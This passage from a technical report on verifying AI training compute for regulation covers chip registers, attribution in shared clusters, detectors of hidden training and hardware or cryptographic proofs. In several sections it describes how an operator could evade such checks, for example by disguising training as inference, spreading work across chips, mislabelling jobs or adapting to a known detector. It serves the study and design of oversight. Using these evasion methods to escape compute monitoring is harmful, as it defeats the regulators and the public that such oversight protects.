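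In the physical-signature method, the auditor records how power draw and network traffic change over time during a known job, then looks for the same pattern later. This avoids converting power to FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code once while taking these measurements, so that later checks need only the sensors. But an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same, and use the saved chip-hours for hidden work. It might also disguise training as inference. Scher and Thiergart think slowing training by about 20% could be enough to do this, a slowdown that a government could easily tolerate.

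All three methods also need physical inspections, because an operator could bypass the meters with a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues consider the methods promising, but expect that operators could evade the sensor-based ones until researchers solve several problems, including how to predict the best utilisation a given job can achieve on a given cluster.

### How large a run the error could hide

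Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and uses them at 40% utilisation all year. They deliver

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

A training run of 10^25 FLOP is 0.8% of that output, or about three days' work for the whole cluster. If the auditor accepts an unexplained remainder of 5%, the company could hide 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six such runs.

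A run of 10^26 FLOP is 7.9% of the year's output, or 29 days' work. A remainder of 5% is too small to contain it. Even so, an auditor whose measurements can be wrong by 5% in either direction might miss the run. If the measured supply happened to be 5% too low, the run would appear as a remainder of only 2.9%, which an honest company could also have. To be sure of detecting a hidden run, the auditor needs an error smaller than half the run's share of the output:

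| Accelerators | Share of a year's output taken by 10^25 FLOP | Error must be below | Share taken by 10^26 FLOP | Error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9% | ±4% | 79% | ±40% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | ±0.4% | 7.9% | ±4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | ±0.04% | 0.8% | ±0.4% |

An error of 4% would be difficult to achieve but may be possible. On large jobs, the chip counters that Nvidia's engineers tested differed from the training software's figures by roughly 2% to 12%. The power-based estimator tested on two V100s had a median error of about 10%, which is too large for a 4% balance. No method tested so far comes near 0.4% on a working cluster. With present methods, compute accounting could therefore be useful for the 10^26 thresholds in clusters of up to about 100,000 accelerators, and for the European threshold in clusters of about 10,000.

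Great Britain's electricity system would not do much better at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its average uplift of 1.46%, applied to the cluster of 100,000, equals 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough for two runs at the threshold. The audit limit of 0.5% equals 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one such run, but Britain meets that limit with millions of physical meters and a long-established settlement process. If a regulator tolerated a gap as large as Jamaica's total losses, the company could hide 33 runs of 10^25 FLOP or three of 10^26.

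Power companies can tolerate gaps of this size because they mainly want to recover their costs, and a small percentage of theft raises everyone's bill only slightly. An AI regulator, however, is looking for a single event, such as the training of one undeclared model, which could matter a great deal even if it used less than 1% of a company's compute.

Monthly balancing would help find a run that used the whole cluster. In 30 days the 100,000 accelerators deliver about 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 in that time takes almost 10% of the output. The company could respond by spreading the work out. If the auditor accepts a remainder of 5% every month, 5,000 accelerators can work on a hidden model all year. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 58 days, within the usual length of a training run. Reaching 10^26 would take 19 months, by which time competitors would probably have released better models.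 Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times.

To catch this, an auditor can add up the monthly figures and look for a small but steady remainder. Only the random errors cancel in the total, as with hourly power readings. A wrong assumption about utilisation would produce the same steady remainder, so the auditor would have to test that assumption separately.

### Chips missing from the inventory

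Even a perfect balance covers only the clusters on the auditor's list. Hidden clusters require a second balance, this time of the chips themselves:

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips found in known clusters

Small percentage differences also affect the result. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and inspectors can locate 99.5% of them. The missing 5,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. Some may be in storage or awaiting repair, so the gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anyone has a hidden cluster.

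Chips are still easier to track than most of what goes into an AI model. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI clusters take up a lot of space and that their chips have relatively few other uses. Data and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a small storage device. Heavy electricity use is also hard to hide, but an auditor who tracked it would have to look into many activities unrelated to AI.

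Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so a regulator can start from a small number of factories. The factories would register with a central authority, and each company that handled a chip would record its transfer to the next company. Inspectors would then visit data centres, check the chips' unique identifiers against the register, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed or replaced them.

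Inspectors could pick chips from the sales records and look for them in the racks to find out whether any had gone elsewhere. They could also pick chips in the racks and look them up in the register to find any that had arrived without a record.

A new register would not include the chips that companies had already bought. Scher and Thiergart would begin with owners' declarations and physical inspections to count the existing stock, then track every change. Sales records could help check that initial count, because sellers have their own reasons to record each delivery. These records are less useful when a buyer resells the chips or smuggles them abroad. The definition of an AI chip also matters, since some chips sold for inference can be used for training.

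Satellite images help find large sites missing from the register. They can show the construction of data centres, chip factories and power lines, and analysts in some countries could start using them immediately. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips, and that analysts may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Cooling equipment may be the best clue. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts and needs a substantial grid connection. A cluster of 5,000 draws only 7 megawatts and is much harder to spot in satellite images.

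An operator could also divide the hidden chips among several smaller sites and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to count chips partly for this reason. With a register, inspectors can tell that 5,000 chips are missing even if no single building looks suspicious. Satellite images and electricity records would then help them decide where to look.

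## Clusters that train models, serve users and run experiments at once

Inspectors who have located every chip and measured a cluster's total computation still have to determine which model each part of it was for. Legal thresholds apply to individual models, but one large cluster may train a model, answer users' questions with another and run dozens of experiments in the same week.

### Shared chips and mixed hardware

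When each chip works on one job at a time, the auditor can add up each job's hours from the scheduler log, even if training and serving alternate every hour. When two jobs share a chip, this method can overcount, because the log could list both jobs for the whole hour and one real hour would appear as two. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran training and serving this way on an H200, the successor to the H100, as separate processes that the chip's driver switched between.

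When training and serving share a chip, splitting each hour equally between them avoids double counting but can misstate how many operations each performed. If each job has the chip for half the time, and training runs at 40% of peak speed and serving at 5%, training performs 89% of the operations. The auditor therefore needs to know how many tokens each job processed as well as how long it ran.

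Clusters also mix old and new chips. In *Part II* of their report on hardware-based guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The Commission's hardware-based formula averages the chips' peak speeds, which works only if all the chips run for the same time at the same utilisation.

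Suppose a job uses 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 4,000 A100s at 20%. Together they perform 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Multiplying the number of chips by their average peak speed and average utilisation gives 3.1 × 10^18, which is about 11% too low. If the newer chips have the lower utilisation, perhaps because they wait for the older ones at every step, this method overestimates the total. Calculating each type of chip separately and adding the results avoids both errors.

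Changing the number format has a similar effect. Kimpson and colleagues list the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion in 8-bit numbers. If a job switches from 16-bit to 8-bit halfway through its run and keeps the same utilisation, an auditor who assumes 16-bit throughout will miss a third of the operations.

A run spread over several sites appears in several logs, possibly under different names. If the sites work at the same time, the auditor adds their totals. If the run moves from one site to another, the second log should begin with a checkpoint that the first site produced. The auditor can link the two logs by comparing the checkpoints' digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents.

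### Restarts, successors and continuous training

Suppose a run becomes unstable at step 400,000, restarts from the checkpoint saved at step 300,000, and finishes at step 1,000,000. The finished model is the product of 1 million steps, but the chips performed 1.1 million. The Commission's list of exclusions does not mention steps lost in a run that later succeeded, so the auditor should report both figures.

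Base models cause a larger accounting problem because many later models can share the compute used to train one. Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and makes 12 products from it, using another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each. Under the Commission's rule on reused weights, each product's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The 12 totals add up to 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, although the cluster performed only 2.7 × 10^25.

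The auditor therefore needs separate accounts for the cluster and for the models. The cluster's accounts count the base model's training once, because they have to match the cluster's measured output, while the models' accounts count it in full for every product. If the shared compute were instead divided among the 12 products, each would have a total of only 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company could lower that further by releasing more products.

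However, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission. For this base model, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second company has to know the first company's compute total to calculate the threshold, and a cloud provider that hosts both has to count their jobs separately.

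Some models have no clear completion date. Erben and colleagues observe that frequent updates make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training every week. The model reaches the European threshold after 30 weeks, without any large training run or new product name to alert the regulator. The developer would have to keep a running total for each chain of checkpoints and check it against the threshold at every update.

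Compute is harder to classify when a developer trains on conversations with users, because the computation that answered a customer also produced private training data. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate such data, so a literal reading would include the compute used for the original answer. A developer could object that it would have answered the customer anyway. Regulators should decide whether this compute counts before developers have large amounts of it to classify.

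### How much of reinforcement learning looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next attempts. Generating attempts, which engineers call sampling or rollout, consists entirely of inference, but the compute it uses counts toward the model's training.

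The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) give an example in which a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count. If the samples have equal lengths and the same dense model generates them and learns from them, the calculation for each token of length is:

- generating 100 samples: 100 × 2P = 200P FLOP
- training on 10 samples: 10 × 6P = 60P FLOP

Here P is again the number of parameters. Sampling takes 200 of the 260 parts, so 77% of the compute in this stage would look like inference. An auditor who counted only the parameter updates would miss more than three quarters of the total. For n samples generated and k kept, the share is

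n / (n + 3k)

If the developer trains on every sample, the share falls to 25%. The ratio of n to k varies widely between methods. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 80 of them. PODS generates all the samples and then discards some, while GRESO skips tasks that it predicts will teach the model little, which cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.35. With some common methods, a task teaches the model nothing if all its attempts get the same score, even though the developer has already used compute to generate them. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a typical ratio from another company and has to ask how many tokens the developer generated and how many it trained on.

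Counting chip-hours gives a different result. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which sampling took from 70% to over 90% of the time in each training step, and measured 49% and 58% in their own tests. According to *SortedRL* (2026), sampling is slow because the model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to load the model's weights and stored intermediate results from memory, so its arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting.

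A single utilisation figure is misleading for a cluster that both samples from a model and trains it. In one measurement in *RollPacker* (2025), sampling took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%. If the developer trained on every sample, sampling performed a third as many operations as training in over three times the time, so its utilisation was about a tenth as high. An auditor who applied the training utilisation to the hours spent on sampling and training would overstate the compute used about threefold.

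Sampling is also hard to distinguish from serving users because developers often use the same software for both, such as vLLM and SGLang. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes modern systems that divide sampling and training between independent groups of GPUs, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports that recent systems increasingly run the two stages in parallel. A group of chips may therefore do nothing but sampling for weeks, next to another group that runs the same software for customers. The survey includes ROSE, which samples on chips that are not busy serving customers, and BiDiRL, which lets either group do the other's work.

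The survey's comparison of sampling with serving suggests how an auditor could tell them apart. In sampling, the tasks come from a list the developer controls, and the same tasks return in later rounds. The software keeps the probability of each generated token because the next update needs it. The model's weights change after every update, whereas a model serving customers would normally keep the same weights for much longer. An auditor can find all of this in software records, but a power meter would not show where the tasks came from or where the answers went.

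Network traffic could reveal that the weights are changing. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, so sending a full copy to the sampling chips after each update would be conspicuous. But AReaL-DTE, also in the survey, relies on fewer than 2% of the weights changing at each step, and it made these transfers about seven times faster within a cluster and 20 times faster between clusters. Faster transfers also make it easier to sample at one site and train at another, in which case an inspector at the sampling site would find only inference.

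### Recognising training from physical readings

Researchers have tested whether a verifier can distinguish training from other work without reading the developer's code. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used the sensors built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) placed a probe around a chip's power cables, and Kimpson used the same type of probe. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility.

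| Study | Material | Readings | Main result | Result on the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU | Nine chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings of 5 seconds on one H200, plus 680 of disguised training | Current, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | Detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
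| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200, with one small model | Current, 200,000 times a second | Flagged at least 99.9% of training periods | Found all 188 episodes hidden within serving |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Total power, 20 times a second | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training | Detected 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

Gargiulo and Kulp found that training was easiest to recognise when the chip updates the parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the power briefly dips. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that shortens the dip by changing only a small set of parameters. A rule designed to detect the dip caught most of the missed cases. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28% to 69%.

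Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises against detectors in five rounds. In the last round, the evader could examine the detector's program, and its methods escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining the detector on those methods restored detection to 100%, but a new method of the same kind could still succeed. The chip readings are also useful only if the operator cannot falsify them.

Even a small error rate matters in a cluster that mostly serves users. The detector identified 98.9% of training and misclassified 3.1% of other work as training. If a cluster spent 10% of its time on training, the detector would report 12.6%, about a quarter too much.

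Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work: idling, reading users' prompts and generating answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the current departed from those recordings. This method needs no examples of disguised training, but it depends heavily on the recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor sounded the alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A dishonest operator could cause a less visible failure by training secretly while the verifier made the recordings. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any extra alarms.

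The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held on every chip in a cluster of 10,000, inspectors would receive over 1,100 alarms an hour. A single alarm is too few to establish the rate, but a large cluster would clearly need a much lower rate. Kimpson also tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on the new recordings. One classified all prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

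The facility-level method of Kimpson and colleagues looks for the rhythm that training produces in power use. In each training step, about once a second, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The detector can follow this rhythm even when the steps speed up or slow down. It needs only two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An operator can hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but the most effective way of doing this nearly doubled the compute that a small model needed to reach the same quality. Some permitted work, such as processing large batches of prompts, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms.

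A detector may show that a cluster is training something, but it does not identify the model. Kimpson and colleagues say their method also cannot determine how large a run is. In a separate study of A100s, they calculated that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. It falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include re-running the declared work. Devices that read the data passing between chips might identify jobs more precisely, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists analysing such data as an unsolved problem.

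None of the four detection studies lists reinforcement learning among the main kinds of work it tested, which is a serious gap. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to disguise because it takes three times as much computation per token as inference. In the example with 100 samples, however, sampling and training together take 260P FLOP for 100 generated tokens, or 2.6P per token, which is only 30% more than the 2P for serving users. A monitor that accepts generating answers as permitted work would probably accept sampling too.

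*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two converge. It is already unreliable for attributing compute. Even a perfect detector would label sampling as inference, and the auditor would still have to find out which model was trained on the samples.

### Sub-meters and formulas

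Landlords have a similar problem when one electricity meter serves a building with several tenants. They can install a sub-meter for each tenant or divide the bill by an agreed formula, such as floor area. Tenants' sub-meters don't cover shared uses such as lifts and corridor lighting, so most buildings need a formula for at least part of the bill.

The method a landlord uses to divide an electricity bill can change a tenant's share considerably. Suppose a building uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours, and the sub-meters of three tenants with equal floor areas record 50,000, 20,000 and 10,000. If the landlord divides the whole bill by area, the smallest user pays for 33,333 kilowatt-hours. If the landlord uses the sub-meters and divides only the remainder by area, that tenant pays for 16,667. If the landlord divides the remainder in proportion to metered use, the tenant pays for 12,500.

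A count of the tokens that each job processed works like a sub-meter. Idle chips are easier to account for than a building's lifts, because they perform no operations and the auditor can leave them out. The compute left to allocate comes from jobs that nobody labelled or that served several models at once.

Formulas for splitting a building's shared bill work partly because the tenants have opposing interests. If one pays too little, another pays too much and has a reason to complain. But the projects that share an AI company's cluster all belong to that company. If it shifts some compute on paper from a model near the threshold to one far above it, nobody inside the company loses anything. An auditor should therefore be wary of any formula that the company can choose after it knows the totals.

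### Rules for allocating jobs

A developer can avoid much of the dispute by labelling each job when submitting it. The label would record the job's purpose, its number format, its starting checkpoint, and the model that will learn from the results. The scheduler would refuse jobs without a label and keep a record of any later change. Most scheduling software could probably store this information with little effort. The label is still the developer's own statement, but it commits the developer before the final total is known, and an auditor can compare it with the job's files.

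Separate partitions, in which a fixed group of chips is reserved for one model, make attribution simpler still, because a meter on the partition measures only the electricity used for that model. The disadvantage is that a developer with strict partitions cannot lend idle serving chips to reinforcement learning at night.

Some jobs will remain unlabelled, perhaps because an engineer bypassed the scheduler to fix a fault. A cautious default would count them toward the model under audit until the developer can explain them, assuming the same utilisation as the cluster's ordinary training jobs. If two models were in training, the unlabelled work would count in full toward each, since either could have used it, but only once in the cluster's total. This default would give developers a reason to label their jobs.

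The rules can be tested on an invented month. A company has 6,000 H100s and 2,000 A100s. Its Model X, a dense model with 100 billion parameters, had already used 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the month began. The logs show the following work, with all jobs in 16-bit numbers:

| Job | Chip-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training of X | 1,000,000 (H100) | 40% | 1.42 × 10^24 |
| Abandoned branch of X | 200,000 (H100) | 40% | 0.28 × 10^24 |
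| Sampling for X | 1,200,000 (H100) | 10% | 0.43 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates to X | 90,000 (H100) | 40% | 0.13 × 10^24 |
| Private synthetic data for X from another model | 600,000 (A100) | 10% | 0.07 × 10^24 |
| Serving users with an older model | 1,000,000 (H100) | 10% | 0.36 × 10^24 |
| Small experiments | 400,000 (A100) | 30% | 0.13 × 10^24 |
| Unlabelled jobs | 500,000 (H100) | Unknown | Unknown |

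The chips were idle for the rest of the month. The developer kept one sample in ten, so sampling took 93% of the chip-hours and 77% of the FLOP in reinforcement learning.

The auditor assigns each job to the model that learned from it. This excludes the small experiments and the work for users. The abandoned branch does not count if the developer can show that no later job used its results, and the unlabelled jobs do not count if the developer can show that they had nothing to do with X. The rules therefore give a range, which the table compares with two cruder methods:

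| Method | FLOP added in the month | Total for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the updates that led to the current model | 1.55 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Apply the rules, with both explanations accepted | 2.05 × 10^24 | 1.005 × 10^25 |
| Apply the rules, with neither explanation accepted | 3.04 × 10^24 | 1.10 × 10^25 |
| As in the row above, but assume 40% utilisation for every job | 4.53 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

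The highest estimate for the month is almost three times the lowest. Under the rules, Model X is above the European threshold whether or not the auditor accepts the developer's explanations. An auditor who ignored sampling and synthetic data would put it below the threshold.

However, the lower figure from the rules is only 0.5% above the threshold, and it assumes 10% utilisation during sampling. At 5%, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor can avoid having to estimate utilisation by counting tokens. If the logs show that X generated 2.14 trillion tokens during sampling, the short formula for inference gives 2 × 10^11 × 2.14 × 10^12, or about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

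A dishonest developer could falsify the labels instead. If it labelled 300,000 hours of sampling as serving users, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the false hours would make up 23% of the 1.3 million labelled as serving. An auditor who picked 20 of those 1.3 million hours at random would have a 99.5% chance of picking at least one false hour. To recognise it, the auditor would check whether the requests came from real customers and whether the model's weights matched a version the company had released.

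## Counts protected by secure chips and cryptographic proofs

An auditor checking such labels still relies on logs that the developer could alter or delete. Researchers have designed records that would be much harder to change unnoticed, either because a protected part of the chip writes them or because a mathematical proof ties them to the computation. These designs are the closest equivalent to a sealed electricity meter, but none is ready to count the FLOP of a large training run.

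### Snapshots of model weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that much of this research builds on. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) The scheme relies on firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware would pause the chip and copy the model weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy would contain only a piece of it. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would keep a digital fingerprint of it. The developer could not predict when the chip would make a copy, so it could not swap in harmless weights beforehand.

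An inspector who later finds the fingerprint can ask the developer for the matching weights and a transcript of the training run that produced them. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. The inspector can calculate the run's training compute from the number of parameters and tokens.

The inspector would also check the chip's serial number and look for signs of tampering. A company that did not want inspectors in its data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site. Inspectors could use a directory of chip owners, like the register that Scher and Thiergart propose, to find out which chips to ask for.

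Shavit acknowledges that firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from other heavy calculations that AI chips run, such as climate models. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the inspections would show only that the monitored chips had followed the rules.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of a company's chips hold evidence of a violation, and an inspector draws n chips at random. Each draw misses the evidence with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding it at least once is

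1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1%, the inspector must draw 299 chips for a 95% chance. Cankaya uses the same formula in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gives 95.1% for 300 checks.

| Share of chips with evidence | Chips to draw for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
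| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the share used for the hidden run, and hardly at all on how many chips the company owns. But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet, so finding it requires a larger sample. If a company hides a run on 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, inspectors need to sample 59, and if it owns a million, they need to sample 598. That is still manageable, whereas compute accounting would need to be accurate to within 0.04% to reveal a run of 10^25 FLOP in a fleet of that size.

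A chip that worked on the hidden run is useful only if it took a snapshot during that run. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips would take at least one in a month, which raises the number of draws needed from 299 to 314. Shavit includes this in a fuller calculation for a company with 100,000 H100s. About 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that passed 10^25 FLOP and continued to at least twice that. The run has to continue past the threshold because a snapshot taken before it is not evidence of a violation. For a run about 13 times as large, 60 inspections a year would be enough.

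Shavit also estimates how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, this would take about 230 people, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

### FLOP receipts

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would count operations as chips perform them, whereas a snapshot shows only which model a chip was working on at one moment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor, and would erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The guarantee processors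 could then sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total or the model's design.

Thousands of chips build on one another's results, so separate counts for each chip would not be enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes attaching a log to all the data a chip sends. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with the number of FLOP each had performed. The receiving chip copies any entry it does not yet have. If it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher of the two numbers.

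Here is a small example with two chips:

| Event | Log after the event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chip B performs 1,000 FLOP and sends the result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chip A performs another 500 FLOP and sends the result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |

If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 after the second event and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Separate entries avoid this. Even for a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes, while the chips typically send each other gigabytes of data.

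When the developer exports a checkpoint, the guarantee processor can sign the log and attach it to the checkpoint. A later run that starts from that checkpoint then inherits its history. If two models share a base, an auditor can combine their receipts without counting the base twice.

A developer could try to hide an earlier model's training history by loading its results as if they were ordinary outside data. One way to prevent this is to require an explanation for data without a receipt, such as an auditor's signed statement that the dataset came from people. Another is to make the developer wait several months before using the data. If each run were limited to 10^26 FLOP and each restart took three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27. For compute declarations, requiring an explanation is better because honest developers reuse checkpoints all the time.

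Like any meter on the chips, a receipt would count some operations that the European rules leave out, so the auditor would still need the developer's job records. It would also count any unrelated work that a chip did earlier in the same session, such as answering users. It might miss the computation used to generate discarded synthetic data if the chips that generated it never sent anything on.

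A receipt can be trusted only if the guarantee processor sees all the data that passes between chips and the enclosure reveals or resists tampering. The list of genuine processors must also be correct, or a developer could build a fake processor that signs false receipts. Finally, each chip's own count must be right, which preventing tampering does not ensure. The count would come from the chip's activity counters, its program instructions or its power use. Activity counters and power readings can be wrong for reasons that engineers have already found in ordinary monitoring.

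### Re-running parts of a training run

An auditor can also confirm a count by repeating part of the training. Shavit adapts a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The auditor picks a segment between two neighbouring checkpoints in the transcript, trains from the first checkpoint on the recorded data and compares the result with the second. If the developer has declared a smaller model or left out data, the result will not match. When a random sample of segments matches, the auditor can multiply the FLOP per step by the number of steps to get the total.

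The auditor also needs to check the first checkpoint, because a developer could split one long run into several and declare each as a fresh start. Shavit would require developers to generate the initial weights from a short number with a public random-number program. The auditor could rerun the program in moments, and the weights of a model with earlier training would not match its output.

To protect the developer's secrets, the re-run would take place on a neutral cluster with no outside connection. The developer would hand over fingerprints of the transcript first, then load the transcript itself into the cluster. Only the result of the check would leave the cluster. Cankaya would use three computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. They would release a result only if all three had computed the same one, so neither side would have to trust the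 other's chips.

The compute needed for an audit depends on how often the developer saves the model. Suppose a run has a million steps and a checkpoint every 5,000. Each of the 200 segments then takes 0.5% of the original compute to repeat. If 10% of the segments were false, the auditor would have to repeat 29 segments, or 14.5% of the run, for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Understated compute is usually easier to catch, because a developer that declared half its model's real size would fail on every segment.

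Repeating single steps takes much less compute. Checking 299 steps out of a million takes 0.03% of the run's compute, but the developer must have saved the model just before each one. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes per save. A developer could keep the weights from before each of the last 100 steps in 81 terabytes, which is practical in a large cluster, but the auditor would have to choose steps during training.

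Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change from one run to the next. If the auditor accepts an approximate match, a developer has some room to forge a transcript. Researchers have published forgeries that pass the 2021 method's checks. Cankaya proposes recording the details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, and has written software that uses them to reproduce exactly the outputs of a model with 4 billion parameters. That test covered inference, but training involves far more communication between chips.

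### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without showing the data. Here the statement would be that a training step, carried out on the declared model and data, produced the recorded result. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a proposal from June 2026, describe how this could work:

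1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model's design, initial weights and dataset, along with a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the chips fingerprint intermediate results in every layer, and an independent device fingerprints the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results.
4. The developer repeats the step, and a program produces a proof that those entries follow from the fingerprinted inputs. The program also updates a running FLOP total and cannot produce a valid proof if the total exceeds the maximum.

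The auditor sees only the fingerprints and the proof, though these reveal the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The developer cannot prepare for the check because the auditor chooses the entries after the developer publishes the fingerprints. By the same sampling formula, if an error affects 1% of all entries, an auditor who checks 4,605 has a chance of about 10^-20 of missing it.

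An auditor who only wants to confirm the FLOP total needs fewer checks. If the model is wider than declared, its weights will not match the published fingerprint. Extra steps will appear in the traffic between servers. Undeclared data will fail a check of the training inputs. If a developer trained on 30% more data than it declared, about 23% of the steps would use undeclared data, and 18 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps.

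Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives identical results. This slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in their test of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. They estimate that fingerprinting would add about 0.5% to 1.5%, and producing the proofs about 0.3%. Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours.

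The test also left out a common technique in which the chips in one server share the work of a single layer. With this technique, the existing settings that fix the order of addition cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that custom software could avoid most of this slowdown, but they have not built it.

So far the scheme covers only the pre-training of dense models, which excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. The scheme suits Llama 3.1 405B, but many newer models use at least one of the three. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the scheme could be extended to each without a new design. For reinforcement learning, they would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

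A more basic difficulty is that nobody has produced such a proof for the backward pass of a complete language model in the number formats that chips actually use. The scheme's designers have chosen a model with only a million parameters as their first target, and they concede that they would have to redesign the scheme if it failed there. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. One of them, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters.

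### What exists in December 2026

The table shows where these designs stood in mid-2026, when the newest of them appeared. Little has probably changed since, because the designers expect most of the remaining work to take years.

| Approach | Available parts | Prototypes and tests | Design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Chips that accept only the manufacturer's signed firmware | None described | Snapshot firmware and chip inspections |
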